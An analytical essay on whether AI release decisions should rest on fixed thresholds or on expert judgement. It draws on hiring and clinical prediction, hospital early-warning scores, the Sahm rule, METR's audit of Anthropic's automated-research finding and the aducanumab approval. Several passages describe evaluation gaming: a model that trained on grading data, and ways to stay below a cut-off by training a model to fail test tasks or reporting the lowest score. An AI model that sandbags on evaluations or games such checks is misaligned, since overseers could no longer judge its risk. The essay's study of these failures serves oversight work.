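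The table gives the correlation between predictions and later outcomes. Weights fitted to one group of people usually predict that group's outcomes better than other people's, because they partly fit chance patterns in the group's data. The third column gives an estimate of how well a formula would predict if its users kept refining the weights with more data. The last column uses a stricter correction and gives an estimate of how well weights from one sample would predict results for the next group of applicants.

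| What they predicted | Judges | Formula | Formula, strictest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance (9 samples) | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work (5 samples) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training (2 samples) | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Students' grades (6 samples) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results (3 samples) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than the judges, or about 43% better under the strictest correction. For advancement and the miscellaneous academic results, that correction removed the formulas' advantage but didn't put the judges ahead. The samples were often small, and individual results varied a lot. In one study of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted success much better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54.

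The most relevant results for AI may come from five of the job-performance samples, in which the formula was a sum or average with equal weights. Equal weights aren't fitted to outcomes, so they need no record of outcomes and can't benefit from chance patterns in a sample. The formula still beat the judges in all five samples, by 0.07 to 0.12, which agrees with what Dawes found about equal weights.

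Why would experts who know the job and the organisation do worse than an average? Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, a standard way of analysing judgement. If a judge has no useful insight beyond the indicators, the model reduces to:

judge's accuracy = *R*ₑ × *G* × *R*ₛ

*R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best formula, *G* is how closely the judge's usual weights match the best ones, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge applies those weights across cases. Suppose the best formula has an accuracy of 0.44, and a judge scores 0.8 on both *G* and *R*ₛ. The judge's accuracy is then 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.28. The two 0.8 values are invented, but they show how moderate flaws in weighting and consistency could together produce the whole gap between the formula's and the judge's accuracy in predicting job performance.

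Inconsistency is especially harmful to the accuracy of judgement. An interviewer might give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and hardly any for the next. A formula that researchers fit to a judge's own predictions generally predicts outcomes better than the judge does, even though the judge's changing weights could in principle reflect real insight into what matters for each person. The formula uses no information that the judge lacks, so its advantage comes from applying the judge's usual weights in the same way every time.

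A doctor and a diagnostic rule can also differ because they use different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences it found mostly to this. In such cases neither is simply more accurate, and the better choice depends on how much harm missed diagnoses and false positives do.

### One vital sign or several

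Hospitals have compared single triggers with combined scores because patients on ordinary wards sometimes deteriorate without anyone noticing in time. Under a single-trigger system, staff call an emergency team when any one vital sign, such as the pulse, passes its limit. Each limit works like a fixed threshold, although the hospital watches several signs. Hospitals that use combined scores add up points for how abnormal each sign is and act on the total.

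British hospitals use NEWS2, an updated version of the National Early Warning Score. It gives a patient up to three points each for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and two more for being on extra oxygen. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency response.

Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 112 (2 points), an oxygen level of 94%, a temperature of 38.5°C and a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1 point each). None of these readings is extreme, and a typical single-trigger system would not raise an alarm, but the total score is 7, high enough for NEWS2 to call for an emergency response. A second patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings scores only 3, although a single limit on pulse might well have raised an alarm. The two patients differ in the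 same way as models A and B in the previous section.

Real patients seem to resemble the first case often enough for the combined score to do better overall. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, a study in an emergency department, cites earlier research in which summed scores were better than single triggers at identifying patients at risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* tested several systems on records from California and Illinois, including Between the Flags, an Australian system in which a single sign outside its marked range can trigger a call. Among patients with suspected infections, NEWS was the best at identifying those who would die, and also those who would either die or be transferred to intensive care.

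However, even the best score could predict poorly. Researchers often measure a score's accuracy by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than for one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For death or transfer among patients without a suspected infection, NEWS reached only 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois.

A hospital can also use both methods, acting on either a high summed score or an extreme value on any one vital sign. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examines the effect of adding the second rule on a 24-bed ward for older patients, where staff would act when a summed score reached 5. Every ten days, the added rule caught about one more real deterioration and raised roughly 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

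The added trigger is worthwhile if a missed deterioration is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm. A nurse's unnecessary bedside visit probably does far less than a thirteenth of the harm of a missed emergency, at least until staff are so tired of alarms that they begin to ignore them. An AI developer that considered a dangerous release 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would accept the same tradeoff if its error rates were comparable. But it doesn't know how many false alarms it would get for each dangerous model it caught.

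An accurate alarm may also do no good, since it can identify a danger without showing how to avert it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of these tools, includes a randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific, so they rarely went off for patients who were fine. Yet when the hospital sent them to a nurse manager in real time, patients were no less likely to die or need intensive care. In another study in the review, deaths fell after two wards introduced automatic pager alerts, but only on the ward with older and sicker patients.

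Nurses notice things that vital signs leave out, such as a patient who looks different from yesterday or insists that something is wrong. Many hospitals therefore let staff call the emergency team simply because they are worried. Douw and colleagues followed surgical patients in a Dutch hospital and reported in 2016 that nurses' recorded worry and the signs behind it predicted deterioration well, and that adding them to the vital-sign score improved its predictions.

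This result supports the value of expert perception, but it isn't evidence that nurses should weigh everything in their heads. The researchers recorded the nurses' worry in a standard form and combined it with the score statistically. An AI developer could treat its staff's impressions the same way, by asking everyone the same questions after a month with a model and specifying in the rule how the answers count. Anthropic's survey questions could have served this purpose if the company had decided beforehand how many worried answers would matter.

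### Calling a recession

Economists use both a single trigger and a judged panel to determine whether the United States is in a recession. The trigger is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 so that the government could send people money automatically when a recession begins. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. A rise of at least half a percentage point means a recession has probably started.

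A panel of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when American recessions began and ended. The members look for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. They consider incomes, employment, consumer spending, sales, industrial production and other measures, without fixed weights. A strict rule about duration would have missed the collapse of early 2020, which lasted only two months, but the panel counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

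The Sahm rule generally identifies recessions sooner than the committee does. The unemployment figures met the rule's condition in the first half of 2008, but the committee didn't announce until December that a recession had begun a year earlier. In 2020, the rule signalled a recession when the April unemployment rate came out in early May, and the committee followed only a month later. The committee deliberately waits until later revisions to the data are unlikely to change its decision, which makes its announcements more useful to historians than to a government that wants to help people before they lose their homes.

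The rule's best-known false alarm came in the summer of 2024. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest average of the previous year was 3.6%, so the rise was 0.53 points and the rule triggered. But output kept growing, unemployment levelled off, and the committee has not dated a recession to that year.

Sahm doubted her rule's recession signal at the time. Immigration had enlarged the workforce, and newcomers looking for their first job count as unemployed even if nobody has been laid off. Her rule can't distinguish them from workers who have lost their jobs, while a committee that also looks at incomes, spending and output can see that the economy is still growing. She had chosen the half-point cut-off to fit past recessions, and there were only seven between 1969 and 2009. A rule based on so few cases may work well until unemployment rises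 for a reason that was unimportant in all of them.

The comparison doesn't show that the committee is more accurate, because economists treat its decisions as the definition of an American recession. By that standard, its decisions can be late but can't be wrong. The rule's speed came with one false alarm in five years of use. That may be acceptable for Sahm's purpose, because the government would have sent some people money they didn't need. Similarly, in AI release decisions, the outcome that would prove a warning right may come long after the time to act on it.

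### The broken leg

Sahm's doubts about her own rule are an example of a problem that Meehl described in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. You then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but anyone can see that he'll stay at home. In such a case, a person should overrule the formula.

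Anthropic faced an easy case of this kind when it discovered that Mythos Preview had trained on the data used to grade a forecasting task. The score no longer measured forecasting, so nobody needed a study of past cases to know that it should be thrown out. The broken-leg example is persuasive because, here too, the fact and its effect on the outcome are unmistakable. The immigration argument in 2024 was less certain because people could reasonably disagree about how much of the rise in unemployment immigration explained.

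Most people who overrule a formula don't have evidence as strong as a broken leg. If they did, the clinicians in Grove's collection should often have outperformed the formulas, because in most studies they had information about the case that the formula did not use. They did so in 8 of 136 studies. Kuncel and colleagues report similar evidence from lens model research, where judges' insights beyond the formula usually have little or no value. They accept that experts may have some important insights, but think the inconsistency of expert judgement outweighs them.

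A judge who catches many of a formula's errors can still make decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a judge overrules it in 20 cases and is right in 8 of them. The judge has corrected two-fifths of the formula's errors but has also turned 12 correct decisions into wrong ones, so the total falls from 80 to 76. To improve on the formula, the judge has to be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree, which is hard when the formula is usually reliable.

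This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If the judge overrules the formula only to hold models back, catching 8 dangerous models may justify 12 unnecessary delays. If the judge overrules it to release models, 12 dangerous releases would be far worse than the 8 delays avoided.

### Release decisions without a record of outcomes

Formulas have been more accurate than people mostly where there were many similar cases and the outcomes later became known. Hospitals see patients deteriorate every week, and employers learn within a year or two how their new staff are doing. AI developers have no comparable record, because no release has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that their frameworks describe.

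A clean record is limited evidence of safety. If a developer has released 100 models without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be almost 3% per release, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Such records are also no use for choosing between methods. Suppose one method lets through a catastrophic model once in 1,000 releases on average, and another does so twice. After 1,000 releases, the worse method would have about a 14% chance of a perfect record, and the better one would have about a 63% chance of having failed at least once. By then the models would also have changed so much that the early releases would be weak evidence about the latest ones.

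Decisions to hold a model back produce even less information. For example, nobody will learn what would have happened if the public had been able to use GPT-6.1 Astra. Employers have the same trouble with the applicants they reject, but they hire enough people to compare strong candidates with weaker ones.

This removes much of the case for rules. A developer can't fit weights to catastrophes that haven't happened, and it can't assume the 10% advantage from Grove's studies or the 50% from hiring, because those figures depend on indicators that had a known connection with the outcome. Doctors know from thousands of patients that a fast pulse is a bad sign and roughly how bad, but nobody has shown how much more harm a model will do if it solves 34 hacking tasks instead of 29.

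Rules also do better when conditions are stable. Kuncel and colleagues argue, against a common objection, that a formula keeps most of its accuracy when a job changes, unless a sign of good performance suddenly becomes a sign of bad performance. They add that early studies of what managers do found much the same dimensions as modern ones. This is convincing for managers but much less so for AI. Anthropic's research tests went from useful to saturated within a few models, and a mechanical rule based on them would have kept producing answers after the tests stopped measuring anything relevant.

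But the lack of outcomes is just as damaging to the case for expert judgement. People become good at predicting things by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong, and the executives who decide on releases have never been able to do this for catastrophic risk. Their knowledge of AI may not make up for that. Many of the clinicians in Grove's collection knew a great deal about their patients, yet neither training nor experience helped them much against a formula. If experts with plenty of feedback rarely beat a simple rule, it is hard to see why we should expect executives with almost none to do better.

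A company without data also doesn't have to rely on an overall impression. Kuncel and colleagues recommend that an employer with too few past cases to fit a formula take weights from published research or ask several experts to set them. The employer then applies those weights to every candidate. A developer could similarly ask the people who now sit in its release meetings to decide how much a worrying outside review should count before they know what the review found.

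The argument from consistency applies best to AI, because a company can test it without waiting for a catastrophe. It could give the same file of results, without the model's name, to several qualified people who don't confer, or to the same person twice some months apart. If the decisions differ widely, some of them must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A mechanical rule would remove that source of error. It wouldn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as trusting a test that misses the danger, and a rule based on such a test would repeat the error more consistently than people would.

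Developers can also collect outcomes for smaller questions. For rare and highly complex jobs, Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors make specific predictions about what a person will do, which others can later verify, so that evidence builds up even from a few cases. Before a release, each panel member could write down the chance that outside testers will get past the safeguards within a month, or that the model will complete a simulated network attack once users have improved the software around it. A formula could make the same predictions from the test scores. After ten releases with ten such questions each, a company would have 100 results for comparing its experts with the formula. Those results would cover ordinary failures that are frequent enough to count, so the company would still need a separate argument that whoever predicts these well will also recognise a coming catastrophe.

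## Auditability and explainability

Nobody can yet judge a release decision by its outcome, so outsiders have to examine how the company reached it. They can do this with three kinds of audit. A procedure audit checks whether the company did what it said it would do. An evidence audit checks whether the test results and reports are sound, and an inference audit checks whether the conclusion follows from that evidence. A company can pass one and fail another, for instance by following its policy exactly while using a broken test.

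### What each method offers an auditor

In the earlier example, a company restricts any model that solves at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks. If it has published the dated rule and the model's score of 34, a procedure audit takes minutes. An evidence audit takes longer, because the auditor needs the tasks, the raw answers and probably the model itself to check that the testers drew out its full ability. An inference audit can confirm that the restriction follows from the rule, but to judge whether a model that solves 29 tasks is safe to release, the auditor needs to know why the company chose 30. If the company never recorded its reasons, the auditor can only report that they are missing.

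With a judged panel, a procedure audit can confirm little more than that the right people received the right documents before they decided, because the procedure was to use their judgement. An evidence audit has more to cover, including impressions that nobody can reproduce. An inference audit has something to examine if the panel gave its reasons, but the auditor must then judge whether those reasons are good enough, and two competent auditors might disagree.

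The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much an auditor can learn from a numeric threshold. In one trial, PhD-level experts worked out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some of them with the model's help. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had stated that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the assisted group would be an important warning. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. It explained that the new figure better represented the obstacles people would face when carrying out a complex protocol in the laboratory.

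The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model stayed clear of both cut-offs. Anyone can confirm this from the card because Anthropic disclosed the change. An inference audit would have to assess whether 1.8 is the right cut-off, which depends on analysis and expert consultations that Anthropic mentions but does not describe. The choice of cut-off could matter for a later model, since the group using the previous model averaged 5.6 failures, not far above the old cut-off.

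Another cut-off appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the company's periodic assessments of the risk from all its models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 cut-off meant to indicate the ability of an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tests had chosen 0.6 by judgement. An auditor can see that the model passed the cut-off, but not why it was set at 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.7.

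### METR's review of the finding on Opus 4.6

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, then defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the Risk Report, it also rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field as "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an outside audit of that judgement.

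Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low in those too. Its tests were mostly saturated, so its main evidence that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers was a survey of 16 staff.

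The survey's 16 respondents judged whether, within three months, modest improvements to the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered estimates of both 1% and 49%. A company that wanted to act at a probability of 1% couldn't have learned from this question whether the probability was that low, even if everyone had answered perfectly.

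The blogger thezvi made much the same objection from outside. He argued that a 10% chance would be enough reason to apply the stricter safeguards, because the company was supposed to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. He also argued that a model that had crossed it might not get many answers above 50%.

Initially, 11 of the 16 respondents chose the lowest answer. Three thought a replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. According to Anthropic, several of these five had given other answers inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report summarized the outcome by stating that none of the participants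 believed the model met the threshold.

That wasn't quite true, because METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question but was counted as a no. Anthropic told METR, though, that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall result. The choice of whom to contact could matter more, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger. If one respondent in ten misread the question, regardless of their answer, about one of the 11 reassuring answers would also be a mistake, and nobody checked those. METR thought people might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations,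 found no sign of strong pressure in them, and rated the problem as minor. thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether the respondents had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes.

METR found other weaknesses in the survey. The survey's title named the stricter safety level at stake, and the table containing the key question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". This wording could have nudged people towards low estimates. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model rather than the final one. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

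The problems with the inference were at least as serious. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted an explicit argument for this, preferably with evidence comparing the fields. It also pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research without automating all of it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress might accelerate enormously, but a survey about replacing whole researchers might not detect it.

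METR separately rated the information Anthropic had given, the reasoning, and its own agreement. The table shows the ratings METR gave the main claims in its updated review, which assumes that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer.

| Anthropic's claim | Information | Reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |
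| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not rated | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Not rated | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of Claude models and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

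In fairness to Anthropic, less depended on the survey than it might seem. The company called the finding "more tenuous than for any previous model" in the system card and had already decided not to let its safeguards depend on it. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had. It would also have had to argue in writing that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own, and it prepared that document anyway.

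### What an audit of a judgement can establish

METR could establish that Anthropic had described one answer wrongly, that the survey question was too coarse, and that the argument skipped a step. Anthropic was expected to revise its report in response, including by restoring the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The survey had asked only about modest improvements, so omitting the word made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

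METR couldn't establish how the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had weighed the evidence when they made the determination. They also relied on qualitative impressions of the model. An auditor who reads a summary of those impressions can't tell whether they were accurate, or whether a few more worrying answers would have changed the decision. The auditor can show that the stated reasons are too weak, but may still not know whether the real reasons were stronger.

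METR's agreement also doesn't show that Anthropic was justified in February. Months of uneventful public use are evidence that a model is safe, but no company can have that evidence before release. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion, its review would have come too late to prevent the release.

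The audit depended heavily on access to private evidence. METR received the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster progress. It also had answers to more than two dozen questions from a previous review. Some of this evidence made the risk look lower, though not by enough for METR to do without outside evidence. The public could have criticised the 50% question, as thezvi did, but couldn't have discovered the missing answer.

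Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could also have vetoed publication altogether. This power is worrying even if a company never uses it, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews they haven't seen. Anthropic reduced the problem by allowing METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a missing review conspicuous. The critical tone of the published version is also reassuring. METR still wants to limit companies to redactions in future.

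When the public can't see part of the evidence, an auditor can at least say whether it matters. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text in a pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In a later review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR made no such assessment in its review of automated research. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than the developer to hide bad news.

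An auditor who only examines the written argument can miss whatever the company left out by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so the usual monitoring couldn't reveal the problem.

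Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, because the February report had not covered these platforms. METR hadn't reviewed the sections on weapons, but even a careful reader would probably have missed the gap, because nothing in the argument pointed to it. Someone would have had to inspect the company's systems to find it.

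For its August Risk Report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model called the misalignment section largely faithful but said part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an important incident when the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

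A company's own model may get more access than most outside auditors, but it is hardly independent, especially when the report is about the risk from such models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Trust had not required one and thinks it should next time.

### Grades for written frameworks

Most outsiders can't see a company's internal evidence, so they grade its published framework instead. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), six researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve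 would have scored 54%.

Companies had the most room to improve in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Their best practices combined would score 75% in this area, while the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%. These results suggest that many companies could make their procedures easier to audit by copying one another, but that none has a good method for showing that its conclusions follow from its evidence.

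These grades measure what companies promise, and a company may behave better or worse than it promised. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their overall percentage is a composite, so a strong section on governance can offset a weak one on risk analysis. The grades are perhaps most useful for measuring how much a procedure audit could check. If a company promises to pause development "as appropriate", an auditor can't show it broke its promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

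The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an AI Safety Index, compared the frameworks of eight developers with the EU's Code of Practice. It found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI described the abilities that would count as dangerous but didn't clearly link those descriptions to particular tests. xAI gave numbers, including its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, but didn't connect them to specific ways harm might occur or to particular safeguards. An auditor could have checked xAI's numbers without learning whether a model that met them was safe.

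Frameworks also change, which complicates any audit that spans more than one version. The SaferAI researchers found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a change log. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the company reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold, so an auditor who had only the current wording would find no problem.

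### What the law lets auditors check

California's SB 53 gives procedure audits some legal force. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although the SaferAI researchers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A breach of a fixed threshold would be fairly easy to prove, and much easier than a breach of a promise to consider all the evidence. If a company promised to release only models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, then released one that answered 2 in 20, a court wouldn't need to assess anyone's judgement.

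This gives companies an awkward incentive to replace numbers with general language, since doing so can reduce their legal risk. The law also doesn't require an outside auditor to check how a company assesses its thresholds. If a company's framework is vague, an auditor working under Illinois's SB 315 would have difficulty too, because there would be few commitments to check the company's conduct against.

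The EU's Code of Practice covers more of what an inference audit needs. In the version that the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories also agree to explain how their thresholds guide risk decisions and to justify why the approach ensures safety. This justification gives an auditor reasoning to dispute, which a threshold alone doesn't provide.

### Explaining a threshold and explaining a judgement

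People affected by a decision usually want reasons rather than an audit. A fixed threshold makes the verdict easy to explain. For example, a company can say it restricted a model because the model solved 34 tasks and the limit was 30. That does not explain why the limit was 30, and someone may have chosen that number only because it seemed about right.

A judged panel has the opposite weakness, since its members can give many good reasons without revealing how much each one counted. Anthropic explained that Opus 4.6 lacked research taste, struggled to revise its plans and couldn't manage vague week-long tasks. These reasons are sensible, but they don't answer thezvi's question about how many staff would have had to say yes to change the finding.

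The US approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 shows that even an independent regulator's published explanation can leave much unanswered. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. More complete data from one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22% compared with a placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit.

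In November 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three committee members resigned.

The FDA published clear reasons for approving aducanumab. The drug removed amyloid plaque, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. US law allows accelerated approval on that basis, with a further trial to confirm the benefit. But the advisory committee had rejected a different argument for the drug and had not voted on whether plaque removal was a good enough predictor.

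The FDA was entitled to do this, because the committee's votes are advisory. The new argument also had some basis. In 2022, lecanemab, a related drug that also removes plaque, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. An outsider could understand the approval from the FDA's reasons, but could not tell how much the conflicting trials had counted against it or what evidence would have led the agency to refuse.

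The FDA published its staff's reviews, including one by a statistician who thought the evidence of benefit was inadequate, so outsiders could see what the agency's experts disagreed about. AI developers rarely publish anything comparable. Their explanations probably need more checking than the FDA's, because they decide whether to release their own products and lack controlled trials of the harm they are trying to prevent.

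The FDA's structured benefit-risk format is a partial remedy. Reviewers fill in a table with rows for the patient's condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, they describe the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another, then they write a summary that weighs all the rows together. An AI developer could use similar rows for the danger, the help that attackers can already get elsewhere, the model's benefits, and the remaining risk after safeguards.

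The FDA's format makes it harder for reviewers to skip a subject and separates what they know from what they conclude. But the agency deliberately chose words over numerical weights, so the most important step, the weighing, still happens in the summary. The FDA was already using the format when it approved aducanumab, and the format didn't prevent the dispute over that decision.

### What a legible judgement records

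An outsider can follow a judgement only if the company records enough to show how the evidence led to the decision. Four things seem especially useful to record, and Anthropic's documents on Opus 4.6 contain part of each.

| What to record | What Anthropic published on Opus 4.6 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators, listed beforehand | The tests and most of their cut-offs | A cut-off for the survey |
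| Weights or ranks | That the finding rested primarily on the survey | How much the saturated tests and other impressions counted |
| Dissent | The first answers of all 16 respondents, in the system card | The same figures in the Risk Report, and the unanswered question |
| What would have changed the decision | That a model over the threshold should get many affirmative answers | How many |

Listing the indicators beforehand prevents a company from deciding afterwards which ones were relevant. The company can rank them instead of assigning numerical weights, which people may not know how to state accurately. Outsiders would learn a lot from the ranking alone. If a company ranks outside testing above staff impressions in January and then lets staff impressions override the test results in June, it has to explain why.

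A record of dissent should include people's original answers and any they gave after discussion. The follow-up on Opus 4.6 may well have corrected real misunderstandings, but someone who read only the Risk Report would not have known that almost a third of the respondents had first given a worrying answer. In August, the Mythos 5 review disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides about whether to raise the rating for misalignment. That is more than most companies reveal, but it would be even more useful to know what the losing side had argued and whether they accepted the result.

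The most informative entry is probably what would have changed the decision. Before the survey, Anthropic could have written that it would treat the threshold as crossed if at least three of the 16 respondents put the chance at 10% or more. This cut-off would have been somewhat arbitrary, as any cut-off is, but the first answers would have met it, since five people chose an option above 50%. Anthropic could still have contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question, but it would have had to explain publicly why it was setting aside its own condition.

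Decision-makers may be wrong about what would change their minds, or may write down a condition they don't expect to be met. Outsiders can discover this only by comparing the written record with later decisions, which is a good reason to date and keep it. Anthropic has provided part of such a record with its 85% cut-off on the CoBench test. Outsiders now know the score at which the test would stop being reassuring, but not what the company would conclude if a model reached it.

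## Gaming a fixed threshold

When a company fixes a cut-off in advance, such as Anthropic's 85% on CoBench, the people who train and test its models know which score to stay below.

Gaming means improving a result on a measure without improving what the measure stands for. A company games the test if it makes its model worse only at the 100 hacking tasks in the test. If it makes the model worse at hacking in general, it has reduced a risk, even if its only motive was to get under a cut-off.

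### Goodhart's law

In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood trace the best-known statement of the problem to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who studied why the government's money supply targets failed to control inflation. Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". People change their behaviour when they know others will use the data to control them.

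Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An inquiry later recommended a method of monitoring deaths in each practice. Applied to old records, it would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known the threshold, because he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. The old records were informative partly because he hadn't been trying to stay below it. A test that separated dangerous AI models from safe ones in the past could lose its value in the same way once a release depends on it.

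Suppose the company that restricts any model solving at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks has a new one that solves 31. It could game the rule in four ways:

- It could change behaviour only near the line, by training the model to fail two of the tasks.
- It could change what it counts, by deciding that a partly completed attack is no longer a solution.
- It could choose which results to report, by running the test five times and publishing the lowest score.
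- It could avoid the measurement, by calling the model a minor update that doesn't need testing.

### Targets in the English health service

All four happened in England's National Health Service. From 2001, the government gave each hospital and ambulance service a rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers who missed the most important ones risked public shaming and dismissal.

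Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies, known as Category A calls, within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40% in that time. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly with each additional minute of response time. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes.

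Services also differed in what they counted as Category A, with some including fewer than 10% of their emergency calls and others more than 50%. The definition was ambiguous, so not all of this variation was gaming, but a service could improve its figures by choosing a convenient interpretation. Hospitals also had to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some met this target by moving patients' trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

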